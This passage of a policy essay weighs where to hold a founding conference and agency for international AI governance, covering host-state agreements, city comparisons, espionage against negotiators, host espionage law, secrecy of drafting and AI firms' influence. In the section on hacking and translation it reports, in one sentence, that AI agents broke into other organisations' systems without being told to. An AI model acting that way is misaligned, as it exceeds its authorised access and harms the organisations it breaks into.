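A host would probably resist the entry clause most, since it might have to admit someone it believed to be a spy. A compromise could let the host object to a named person on security grounds and leave the decision to the arbitrators. The host would then have to show them some of its evidence, which intelligence services are very reluctant to do.

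The headquarters agreement should also be enforceable in the host's own courts. In 1987 Congress ordered the PLO's mission to the UN to close. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration, but it refused. In June 1988 an American federal judge ruled that Congress had not clearly overridden the UN headquarters agreement, so the mission stayed open.

A permanent agency would need further terms on taxes, on residence permits for staff and their families, and on who keeps its files if the host leaves. Its inspectors would also need American and Chinese visas to visit data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. An agreement with Switzerland could not provide these, so the charter would have to guarantee them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must give approved inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, so that a state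 cannot delay an inspection by withholding visas.

### Philadelphia, Versailles and Paris

Research on how countries write constitutions pays some attention to location. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, the political theorist Jon Elster lists location among fourteen things that the designer of a constituent assembly could choose, along with the assembly's size, seating, secrecy and duration. These choices are meant to reduce the effects of bias, private interest and passion, and to help members become better informed. In an earlier essay, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, he advises against meeting near an army or in a capital or major city, where crowds can threaten the members.

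The Estates-General of 1789 shows why. It met in May at Versailles, beside the royal palace and about twelve miles from Paris. On 20 June deputies of the third estate found their hall locked on the king's orders, so they met in an indoor tennis court and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. In early July the king gathered troops around Versailles and Paris. The revolt in Paris that month ended the threat from the army, but it also showed how much power the city's crowds had.

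By September, moderate deputies wanted to move the assembly further from Paris, but the king refused. On 5 October thousands of people marched from Paris to Versailles, and some occupied the assembly's hall. The royal family went to Paris with them the next day, and the assembly followed later that month. Jean-Joseph Mounier, a leading moderate who had been presiding when the crowd arrived, soon resigned.

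Philadelphia was also a major city, the largest in the United States, but its crowds did not threaten the 1787 convention. The delegates still had reason to think about policing, because in June 1783 several hundred unpaid soldiers had surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting. Pennsylvania's government would not call out its militia, and Congress fled to Princeton. The convention met in the same building four years later and gave Congress the power to govern its own federal district.

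A modern host would probably protect foreign ministers from a mob, but it could still keep delegates out, more likely by refusing visas than by locking the hall. Elster's other comparison may be more useful. He contrasts the intense focus of the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly, which kept breaking off to pass laws and run the country. Ambassadors in Geneva or New York would face similar interruptions because they have trade, health and human rights meetings to attend. A remote venue would avoid that, but it would exclude states that cannot send a second team.

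The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from two eighteenth-century national assemblies. Elster himself thinks designers must often settle trade-offs by intuition.

### How three agencies got their seats

The IAEA's statute did not specify a host city. The commission that prepared the agency's first meetings recommended Vienna, and the members confirmed the choice in October 1957. Austria had regained its independence two years earlier, after a decade of occupation by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and had then declared itself neutral, so both superpowers could accept Vienna. Austria later built a large complex for the IAEA and other UN bodies, which it rents to them for seven euro cents a year.

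Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands all wanted to host the chemical weapons inspectorate. The Netherlands won in 1992 after offering generous support, and the convention names The Hague as the seat. Moving the inspectorate is almost impossible because it would require an amendment, which any member, including the Netherlands, can defeat by voting against it. A host that is unlikely to lose an agency has less reason to meet its needs.

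Germany led the campaign to create the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) and hosted its founding conference in Bonn in January 2009, but lost the headquarters to Abu Dhabi that June. The United Arab Emirates had promised about $136 million for the agency and up to $50 million a year in loans for energy projects in developing countries. As consolation, Bonn got an innovation centre and Vienna a liaison office.

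If any country can bid to host the agency, a rich one could offer computing power as well as money, and poorer members might vote based on the offer rather than the city's merits. The conference could exclude the United States and China from bidding, and require the other candidates to put everything they offer into a common fund that would keep the money even if they lost. Few governments would bid on those terms, so a cap on offers is more realistic. Members should choose the city by secret ballot after the charter is finished, and be able to move the agency later by a two-thirds vote.

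### Seven cities compared

The numbers of missions in the table are approximate, and the columns on entry and legal protection involve some judgment.

| City | Alliances and economic dependence | Resident missions | Entry for all delegations | Legal protection | Costs for poor states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Neutral, outside NATO and the EU, but dependent on exports to the EU and United States | About 180 states | Generally good | Long practice; a 2007 law lets the government grant conferences immunity | Very high prices, but most states have staff there |
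| Vienna | Neutral, in the EU | Over 100 states | Good; admitted sanctioned Russians in 2023 | Long practice with the IAEA and UN | High prices; fewer missions |
| The Hague | In NATO and the EU; has limited chip-equipment exports under US pressure | About 100 embassies | Generally good | Long practice with courts and the OPCW | High prices; fewer missions |
| Singapore | US security partner; China is its largest trading partner | About 70 | Good for officials, less so for activists | Has an immunities law but little experience with large treaty bodies | High prices; long flights from Africa and Latin America |
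| New York | One of the two AI powers | Nearly every UN member | Repeated visa refusals | Detailed agreement, weakened by the security reservation | Very high prices, but nearly every state has staff there |
| Shanghai | The other AI power | Consulates only; embassies are in Beijing | At Beijing's discretion; about a dozen states recognise Taiwan instead | Hosts a development bank, but has little record in disputes | Moderate prices; China might pay |
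| Nairobi | US security partner with large debts to China | About 100 | Fairly good; most visitors apply online | Decades of practice with UN bodies | Lower prices; short flights for East Africa only |

Resident missions matter because they let a poor state send a diplomat who already lives in the city. Putting the agency in a developing country does little for developing countries that cannot afford to send someone to its meetings. The International Seabed Authority is in Kingston, Jamaica, where few of its members have embassies, and its assembly has often struggled to get the half of its members it needs to make decisions.

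A host country's membership of the International Criminal Court also affects who can enter without risking arrest. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Kenya are members, unlike the United States, China and Singapore, and must arrest people the court wants, including Vladimir Putin. This would affect few negotiators, but it could complicate a signing ceremony for heads of state. But Switzerland's foreign minister said in August 2025 that Putin would have immunity if he came for a peace conference, and Kenya welcomed Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2010 despite a warrant for his arrest.

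### The cases for Geneva and Singapore

Guerreschi gives four reasons for choosing Geneva: nearly every UN member has a mission there, many technical UN agencies are based there, it is traditionally neutral ground, and an AI agency would bring it thousands of jobs. The jobs give Switzerland a reason to offer to host the agency, but they don't give other countries a reason to accept.

His first point is the strongest, as his own campaign shows. In March 2024 his earlier project, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, consulted four African and South American states at their missions in Geneva and met three ambassadors. A small nonprofit could not easily have visited four capitals on two continents in a month. The presence of technical agencies is a weaker reason to choose Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union has expertise in standards, but no UN agency in the city has experience of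 inspecting frontier AI developers.

It has also become harder to present Switzerland as neutral. It adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia has since said it no longer regards the country as neutral. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, which it cut to 15 per cent that November after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. Washington could apply the same pressure if it disliked how Switzerland handled a conference. China, however, has continued to use Geneva, where its vice premier, He Lifeng, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for trade talks in May 2025.

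Guerreschi has since turned to Washington, where the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI held its first roundtable. That does not weaken the case for negotiating in Geneva once governments agree to talk.

The published case for Singapore is about business. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there, Anthropic has advertised local jobs, and the Chinese firm Tencent has increased its investment, according to Fortune (2026). An executive at the Israeli firm Bright Data said that all the AI companies he worked with, whether from China, Korea or Japan, used Singapore as a hub. Delegates there could question engineers from American and Chinese companies without a long flight.

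But a treaty body that falls out with Singapore's government cannot move as easily as a company can. In 2006 Singapore barred 27 activists whom the International Monetary Fund and World Bank had accredited for their annual meetings, and admitted most of them only after the two institutions protested. Singapore's position between the powers is also fragile. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, the American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts companies based in the United States. If that is accurate, Washington can influence how much computing power Singapore gets.

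Singapore is a good place for a short meeting between the two powers, as it was for Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. Geneva, with Vienna as a backup, is better for a founding conference of 150 states because far more delegations could take part properly.

### Switzerland's plans for 2027

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, directly before or after the International Telecommunication Union's annual AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. It expects the main event to cost around 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets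 out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The summit's two priorities are prosperity through AI and the safe, trustworthy use of AI. Neither is a mandate to draft a treaty, and the summit's two days would be too short to draft one. But a group of middle powers could use the summit to announce a founding conference and open talks with Switzerland on a host-state agreement. Many of the officials they would need to persuade will have met in New York the month before, at the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue.

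### Talks in Manhattan and Shenzhen

The United States and China instead take turns hosting their talks. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent and He negotiated for twelve hours in September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan and agreed to reconvene two months later in Shenzhen. The leaders' meetings in 2026 also alternate between the countries, from Beijing in May to Washington and then Shenzhen, with Miami to follow in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

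In 2025 Bessent and He held their trade talks in third countries, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Alternating between American and Chinese cities is fair to both countries, since each hosts half the time and a host that mistreats its guests can expect the same in return. Other governments don't benefit from this arrangement, because they have no right to enter a bank's offices or the secluded guesthouse in Shenzhen where the leaders talked, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They learn what happened from whatever the two sides choose to publish.

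This may be acceptable for a hotline between two capitals, but at a founding conference it would leave other states dependent on whichever power was hosting. The Miami meeting shows the risk, because it takes place at a G20 summit. In November 2025 Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to that summit, although it is a G20 member and was then chairing the group. The G20 has no charter or host-state agreement that South Africa could invoke.

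The two powers could still settle their main differences in their own cities and then bring their agreement to a conference elsewhere, as long as the conference's rules let other states change it.

### Rotation, split sites and remote participation

A founding conference could move between cities so that no host controlled all of it. The Law of the Sea conference opened in New York, went to Caracas, and then alternated mainly between Geneva and New York. Moving would also let delegates avoid a host that had behaved badly at the previous session. But the host of the last session would have the most influence, because that is when states make their final concessions. Delegates should therefore choose that venue at the start.

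Rotation also lets each host change the agenda. Britain's 2023 summit concentrated on AI safety, while France's in 2025 and India's in 2026 gave much more attention to investment and development. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). A conference with a fixed mandate would be less likely to change focus with each host. It could hold an early session in Nairobi, where African governments could more easily send experts, and return to Geneva for the rest.

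The permanent agency could divide its work between cities instead. Its council might meet in Geneva, with its laboratory in Singapore and a second copy of its inspection records in Nairobi. No host could then shut down the whole agency. But the travel and extra offices cost money, and the arrangement can be hard to undo. The European Parliament moves from Brussels to Strasbourg and back twelve times a year because the EU's treaties require it. In 2014 the EU's auditors estimated that staying in Brussels would save €114 million a year, but France can veto the change.

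Remote participation is the cheapest way to include poor states, and it suits meetings that don't involve much bargaining. In November 2026 the United States and China held the first meeting of their Board of Trade by video. But when the UN's climate negotiators met online for three weeks in 2021, they took no formal decisions, and delegates from developing countries complained about poor connections and meetings in the middle of the night. Remote delegates also miss the small private meetings, and their governments can be less sure who else is listening.

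Remote voting would still be useful because a delegate whom the host refused entry could vote from abroad while the arbitrators considered her case. But hosts might refuse more visas if a refusal no longer stopped a delegate from voting, so the conference should move to its reserve city if the host lost the case and still kept her out.

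## Protecting the negotiators from surveillance

A host-state agreement can keep the police out of the conference building, but not a foreign intelligence service. Another government may be able to read or overhear delegates' reports home, the instructions they receive and their conversations with allies in hotel rooms. The most valuable thing it could learn would be a delegation's fallback position, the worst terms the delegation would accept before giving up on an agreement.

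### What a fallback position is worth

Suppose a great power and a coalition of middle powers are bargaining over how many surprise inspections the agency may make each year in the great power's data centres. The great power would accept up to 40 rather than have no charter, and the coalition's governments have told their negotiators to settle for 10 if they must. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might agree on about 25. But if the great power has read the coalition's instructions, it can offer 10 and refuse to move, knowing the coalition will accept.

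The advantage is easy to calculate when the great power can make one final offer. Suppose it doesn't know the coalition's minimum and thinks any number from 0 to 40 equally likely. An offer of *n* inspections then has an *n*/40 chance of success, and if it succeeds, the great power gets 40 − *n* fewer inspections than it would have tolerated. Its expected gain is:

(*n* ÷ 40) × (40 − *n*)

The great power's expected gain is highest at *n* = 20, where the offer succeeds half the time and the gain averages 10. If the great power knows the coalition's minimum, it offers exactly that, always succeeds, and gains 20 on average. Interception therefore doubles the great power's expected gain and reduces the coalition's from 5 to zero.

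In this example, interception also prevents the talks from failing, because a well-informed power makes fewer offers that will be rejected. That is an argument for tolerating some interception, but the coalition gains nothing from the extra agreements, since each gives it only the least it would accept.

Intercepted messages can also make votes cheaper to buy. If 150 states vote and two thirds must approve, 51 can block. A power that already has 45 votes against the proposal needs six more, and the messages could show which governments are wavering and what each wants.

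### Five conferences and buildings

Delegations at the 1945 San Francisco conference sent coded messages home through commercial telegraph companies, which had to give copies to the US authorities under wartime censorship. Declassified American records show that American codebreakers solved French and Latin American codes, among others. *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime* (Schlesinger 1995) examines how codebreaking affected the birth and structure of the UN. It is harder to say how much the intercepts affected the outcome, since the smaller states already feared that the great powers would walk out if they lost the veto.

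In January 2003 an official at the US National Security Agency emailed his British counterparts to ask for help monitoring members of the UN Security Council, which was debating whether to authorise an invasion of Iraq. He singled out Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea, and asked for their voting plans and negotiating positions. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British agency GCHQ, leaked the email, and The Observer published it that March. Britain charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004.

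The prosecution makes it nearly certain that the email was genuine, but the email was only a request and doesn't prove what anyone collected. Mexico's ambassador at the time, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, later said that diplomats from six undecided countries met privately one evening to work on a compromise, and that American diplomats told them the next morning it was a bad idea. Middle powers that try to form a founding coalition should expect similar attention.

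In 2004 Australia was negotiating with Timor-Leste, a much poorer neighbour that had been independent for only two years, over oil and gas under the sea between them. According to a former Australian intelligence officer known as Witness K, Australian agents hid microphones in government offices in Dili under cover of an aid project to renovate those offices. The treaty that followed in 2006 gave each country half the revenue from the largest gas field and postponed settling a permanent border for fifty years.

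The allegation became public in 2013, when Timor-Leste went to arbitration to void the treaty. Australia has neither confirmed nor denied the bugging, but it prosecuted both K and K's lawyer. K pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to reveal secret information, which strongly supports attributing the bugging to Australia. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, including those about future border talks. This is a useful precedent, though the order came ten years after the alleged bugging. Timor-Leste later dropped the arbitration and negotiated a new treaty, which in 2018 gave it at least 70 per cent of the revenue from the same field.

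It is less clear who spied on the nuclear talks between Iran and six other powers. In June 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that it had found spyware at venues for the talks, which the press identified as European hotels. Kaspersky did not name a government, but many analysts suspected Israel, which opposed the deal and was not part of the talks, because the code resembled spyware they had earlier linked to it. Israel denied involvement. Swiss prosecutors found malware on many computers at a Geneva hotel but closed their investigation in 2016 without identifying the culprit. Negotiators at an AI conference would also have to worry about spying by outsiders, such as firms or governments that wanted the conference to fail.

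The evidence of surveillance is weakest for the African Union (AU). China paid for the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state company built it. In January 2018 Le Monde reported, relying mainly on anonymous AU sources, that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, until the AU's technicians noticed in 2017. The technicians reportedly also found hidden microphones. China called the report absurd, and the AU's leaders dismissed it in public. But the AU's leaders had reasons not to embarrass a major donor, so their denial is weak evidence against the report. An AI agency that accepts a free building should at least have its own engineers on site from the start of construction.

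### Crypto AG and Swiss neutrality

Meeting in a neutral country, even Switzerland, does not guarantee delegates confidentiality. Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which trusted the company because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. It sold most customers weakened machines so that its owners could read their messages.

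The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in February 2020. They had seen the CIA's internal history of it, so the attribution is about as firm as any in intelligence. They reported that the Americans were reading the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David talks, while President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company.

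Neutrality made this worse for the customers by giving them a reason to trust equipment they couldn't check. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The buyers were mostly small and middle-sized states, the kind that an AI conference would need to protect.

A neutral host country has other advantages, but it can't protect messages once they leave the building, and its intelligence service may share what it knows with a friendly great power.

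### What Austrian and Swiss law punishes

Whether a host country's police can investigate a spy depends on its criminal law. Austria's main espionage offence covers only secret intelligence work that harms Austria (JUSLINE, *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*), so a foreign agent could spy on the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna without committing it. A separate offence covers military intelligence work for a foreign power, whether or not it harms Austria (JUSLINE, *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*).

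Austrian politicians have known about this gap for years. A 2023 motion in Parliament would have extended the main offence to cover spying on any foreign state or international organisation, and in 2024 the justice ministry told Parliament that it was working on a reform with the same reach.

The bill that the government presented on 11 November 2026 is narrower. According to trend's *Spionagegesetz*, it sets a prison term of up to five years for spying on EU bodies or on international organisations with their seat in Austria. NEOS (2026), one of the governing parties, stresses that prosecutors would no longer have to show harm to Austria in such cases. ERR's *Austria muudab Vene spionaaži piiramiseks seadusi* reports that the foreign ministry expects the law to take effect in February 2027.

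The *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), in droit-bilingue.ch's unofficial copy, punishes political espionage only when it harms Switzerland or its citizens, inhabitants or organisations. A diplomat who lives in Geneva might count as an inhabitant, but a delegate who flies in for five weeks probably would not. Another article in the same copy punishes military espionage by one foreign state against another on Swiss soil. Whether Switzerland plans a reform like Austria's is unconfirmed.

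| Target of the spying | Austria, current law | Austria, 2026 bill | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host country | 6 months to 5 years | Up to 10 years | Up to 3 years, more in serious cases |
| An international organisation based there | No espionage offence unless Austria is harmed | Up to 5 years | Depends on whether it counts as a Swiss inhabitant or organisation |
| Another state's military secrets | Up to 2 years | A higher maximum | Up to 3 years |
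| Another state's political secrets | No offence unless Austria is harmed | Only if Austria's interests are also at risk | Only if Swiss interests or inhabitants are harmed |

Neither system suits a founding conference well. The conference is temporary, so it may not count as an organisation with a seat in Austria, and its delegations belong to foreign states. Unless a court accepted that advanced AI was a military matter, the delegations' instructions on inspecting commercial data centres would count as political secrets, which have the least protection.

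The Austrian bill might help protect negotiators indirectly. A March 2026 draft counted any act liable to endanger Austria's reputation, security or prosperity as detriment to Austria, according to Kurier's *Justizministerium plant strengere Regeln gegen Spionage*. A prosecutor could argue that bugging a delegation in Vienna harms Austria's reputation as a host. Spying on another EU country could also count as harm to Austria, according to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?*, but a delegation from Kenya or Brazil could not rely on that.

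A broad definition of espionage is also risky. The FPÖ (2026), the far-right opposition party, claims that the bill targets journalists and whistleblowers instead of real spies. The party benefits from attacking the government, but an official who wanted to expose misconduct at an AI agency might well hesitate if prosecutors could call the disclosure espionage.

A host-state agreement could close the main gap by requiring the host to treat the conference and every delegation as protected organisations. Parliament would probably have to change the criminal code first, because a government can't create a criminal offence by signing an agreement.

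Even under a perfect law, the host could prosecute few of the people responsible, because diplomats have immunity and the host can only expel them. The magazine trend reports that Austria has expelled eight Russian diplomats and refused 63 visas since the present coalition took office. Such measures can help protect a conference from spies, but the host could also use them to keep out delegates.

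The security expert Martin Kreutner, quoted in Heute's *A bisserl absurd*, points out that almost every embassy in Vienna, not only Russia's, has antennas on its roof. An Austrian government that investigated all of them would have to confront friendly countries as well. The prosecutors' association says its members can't handle the extra cases with their present staff. The intelligence historian Thomas Riegler welcomes the reform but doesn't expect it to reduce spying by itself.

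The bill might do more about local helpers. It would punish both recruiting an agent and agreeing to be one. Vindobona's *No More “Island of Spies”* describes foreign services finding people on social media and paying them about 100 euros for a drone photograph. A conference's local staff would have no immunity for such work.

The host country may also spy on delegates. In July 2025 Austria's lower house voted 105 to 71 to let the domestic intelligence service read suspects' encrypted messages, according to TRT Global's *Austria passes bill on monitoring suspects' encrypted messages*. The law limits this to suspected terrorism and threats to the constitutional order, for three months at a time with possible extensions. Investigators would install malware on phones and computers, and messenger companies would have to help in secret, according to heise online's *Austria*. The system could be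 ready by the end of March 2027 if the constitutional court allows it. Any agreement with Austria should ban using the system against delegates and conference staff.

### Hacking and translation with AI

Interception used to take a lot of skilled labour, because people had to break into each delegation's systems, translate what they found and pick out what mattered. AI systems in 2026 can do much of this with little supervision, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. Small delegations that once didn't justify the labour could now become targets, and more governments and firms could have the means to attack them.

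The same systems can find weaknesses for the defenders to repair. That helps a foreign ministry with a security team much more than one with a single overworked technician. Small states may therefore become less secure even if defence and attack improve equally, so the conference would have to pay for a shared team to repair their equipment.

Delegations may also give away their secrets voluntarily. If a delegate asks an AI service to rewrite an article "so that we could live with ten inspections", the company that runs the service now holds the delegation's fallback position. If the company is American or Chinese, it must obey the laws of a government the delegation is negotiating with. In 2008 the US Congress gave intelligence agencies the power to make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens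 to assist the state's intelligence work.

An AI firm can promise not to store or study its customers' text. A delegation can't easily check that promise, and the firm may have to break it if its government issues a secret order. The firm could also have its own interest in the negotiations, since the agency would regulate it.

Banning these tools would most hurt the delegations with the fewest lawyers and translators. The conference could instead run translation and drafting systems offline on its own machines, so that their developers would never receive the text. Several companies publish models that anyone can run this way. They may be less capable than the best commercial systems, and somebody would have to check the translations.

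Computer security cannot stop AI from inferring a government's fallback position from public material. A system could compare the government's speeches, past votes, trade and domestic politics to estimate what it would accept. The accuracy of these estimates is unknown, but even a rough one would be useful to whoever made the offer. Delegates could respond by saying less in public, but their parliaments and voters would then know less too.

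### Rooms, laptops and paper

The simplest defence is for delegations to inspect the meeting rooms together. Technicians chosen by different regions could search the rooms before each session, with American and Chinese technicians present but not in charge. Each side would then have someone to catch the other planting a device. A search would miss devices planted afterwards and any the technicians couldn't recognise, and the technicians would learn a lot about the building's defences. Delegates' hotel rooms would be much harder to cover.

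To guard against tampered equipment, the conference could buy 500 identical laptops, let any delegation choose some at random to take apart, and hand out the rest by lottery. If a supplier had tampered with 25 of the 500 and auditors examined 50, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one bad machine. If the supplier had tampered with only one, the chance would be 10 per cent, but the supplier couldn't know which delegation would get that machine in the lottery. The audit works only if the auditors can recognise tampering, and with modern chips they might not be able to.

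For the most sensitive sessions, delegates could leave every device outside and work from numbered paper copies that they collect at the door and return at the end. This removes most opportunities for hacking, but it makes the work slow and awkward when a text exists in six languages. A bribed interpreter could still leak what was said, and delegates' reports to their capitals could still be intercepted.

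Governments can reduce how often their delegates need to message home by sending a minister with broad authority instead of a diplomat who must ask about every change. The coalition in the earlier example could also give its delegates no secret fallback. If its parliaments publicly fixed the minimum at 20 inspections, the great power would learn nothing by spying and would still prefer 20 to failure. But if the great power would accept at most 15, the talks would collapse over a number that the coalition had chosen partly for effect.

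Guerreschi has a more ambitious proposal. *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* describes a Trustless Computing Certification Body, which would certify computers and networks for diplomatic communications, and a related system called Seevik Net. "Trustless" means that users wouldn't have to take any one supplier's or government's word, because the design and assessment would be transparent and decentralised. According to the paper, the body was launched in Geneva in June 2021, and more than fifteen states and intergovernmental organisations had shown interest by 2023. Guerreschi hopes that such equipment would also allow fair negotiations at a distance.

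This is the right response to Crypto AG, whose customers had no independent way to check what they had bought. Governments have shown interest, but they are still far from using such a device for their secrets. If many delegations relied on one certified system, an intelligence service that broke into it could read all their messages, as the CIA could with Crypto AG's machines. Guerreschi also wants the body to certify the control systems of frontier AI, so a corrupt assessor could undermine both the negotiations and the agency's later work.

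His 2023 plan also has a timing problem. The constituent process would create the body as one of three intergovernmental organisations, but delegates would need its equipment before the body existed. A founding conference could more realistically start with a small audit team and buy equipment from several suppliers, so that one compromised product didn't expose everybody. Neither measure would stop a determined great power from reading some delegations' messages.

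### Closed drafting and recorded votes

The people who will live under the charter have a claim to know how their delegates bargain, and this counts against secrecy. The 1787 convention in Philadelphia met behind closed doors and forbade its members to publish or repeat what anyone said. William Pierce, a delegate from Georgia, recalled that when somebody dropped a copy of the proposals, George Washington scolded the members and left the paper on the table for its owner, but nobody dared to claim it.

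James Madison said decades later that the convention would never have produced a constitution if its debates had been public. In private, members could change their minds without appearing to surrender, and could try out a concession before committing to it. Elster agrees that secrecy makes compromise easier. In the French assembly of 1789, by contrast, deputies spoke before crowded public galleries, and supporters of a strong royal veto received threats.

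Elster's case for publicity is that it restrains naked self-interest. A delegate who has to speak in public will present a demand as good for everyone, even if he cares only about his own state. He may then have to change the demand to make his argument believable, and he can't easily drop the argument when it stops suiting him. At the closed Philadelphia convention, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said bluntly that their states would stay out of the union unless the Constitution protected the slave trade. The convention gave them twenty years of protection.

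A great power might be equally blunt in a closed meeting on AI, for instance by demanding an exemption for its own companies. The demand would be harder to defend before its own public and the governments of poorer states whose companies got no exemption. Publicity would not necessarily make it drop the demand, because many voters might like the exemption.

Surveillance also weakens the case for complete secrecy. Closing a session keeps out journalists, citizens and states without strong intelligence services, but perhaps not Washington or Beijing. Publishing drafts gives everyone what the best-informed delegations may already have, and leaves much less reason to steal them. It doesn't expose fallback positions, which appear in delegations' instructions rather than in drafts.

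The conference could therefore keep the bargaining private and make its results public. Small groups would draft in closed sessions and keep no record of who said what. The conference would publish each finished article, and parliaments, researchers and firms could study it in the week delegations have before a vote. The conference would record how each state voted on contested articles and on the whole charter.

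A secret ballot would protect small states from punishment less than it appears to, because a great power might still learn how a state voted by reading its delegates' messages. Secret ballots make more sense for choosing officers or a headquarters city, where a vote reveals less about what a government has agreed to.

Publishing drafts would attract lobbyists as well as scrutiny, and the richest firms would be best prepared to comment within a week. Delegates might also try to settle everything in a hotel before the formal drafting group met. The conference could limit such private deals by applying the one-week rule to articles introduced by surprise, even if that meant missing the closing date.

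## Limiting the influence of leading AI firms

A founding conference would depend on a few companies for much of its information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors train the most capable models, and they run or rent the data centres that inspectors would visit. They also employ many of the people who could judge whether an inspection method would work. Their home governments would probably ask them for advice before writing the delegates' instructions, and might copy some of that advice word for word.

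AI companies don't all want the same rules. A leading developer might welcome expensive safety tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford, while a company that gives its models away might oppose any rule on releasing them. But each would care far more than most governments about the details of a treaty article on inspections, and could spend more to shape them.

### Four ways to influence a conference

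A company with observer status can listen to debates, speak when the chair allows it and find out early which articles threaten it. This is the most visible kind of influence and the easiest to regulate, because the conference decides whom to admit.

Lobbying at home is harder to see and often more effective, since a company that persuades the US government doesn't need to persuade 150 delegations. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them from every customer (Kelvin Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, Associated Press, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, influenced how the government applied the restriction (cited in Exame, *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes*,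 2026). If so, conference rules could not have limited that influence. The episode also shows that the US government can overrule a leading AI firm.

Companies can also lend staff to delegations. At the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, a private company in Virginia that runs the Marshall Islands' ship register has long helped to represent the country. Such an arrangement gives a small state expertise it could not otherwise afford, but the experts work for a company with its own interests. Rich states borrow staff too. Tanner and colleagues report that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 proposes a national security reserve for AI, drawn from the private sector. Its members would be obvious choices to advise an American delegation, and many would presumably expect to return to their companies.

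AI firms' control of evidence may be their greatest source of influence. If a developer says that inspectors can't examine a model without exposing trade secrets, few delegations could tell whether this is true. Even the US government sees unreleased models only under voluntary arrangements. Delegates who use a company's translation tools may also reveal their negotiating positions to it.

### How companies escaped most of a treaty

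The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as non-voting observers. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed participants and gives the fullest account in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*.

In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should sit in the drafting group, which would keep out companies and campaigners. Canada and Britain supported the proposal, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that attended the talks. The official record, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), treats this as a decision the negotiating committee had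 taken, but the ICC says the committee never formally approved the proposal by consensus.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked in January 2023 to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work. Four governments supported closer observation, but Britain and the EU wanted to keep the restriction, and the others agreed. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered a compromise in which everyone would receive the new drafts within days of each drafting session, with reasons for the changes, and could propose wording at the full meetings before and after each session.

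Hoxtell found that campaigners had little time to comment and could not consult their own members because the drafting group's papers were confidential. Governments defended the closed group as faster and complained that their positions had been leaking. Anonymous sources cited in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* suggested that the group was also closed because the secretariat wanted the United States to sign and was under American pressure. But civil society groups took part when the Council of Europe updated its privacy convention, as Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* points out.

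The Council of Europe's AI treaty lost some of its coverage of companies during drafting. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* describes a January 2023 draft that treated public and private actors alike. The United States insisted that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. The EU wanted the treaty to cover all companies unless a state opted out.

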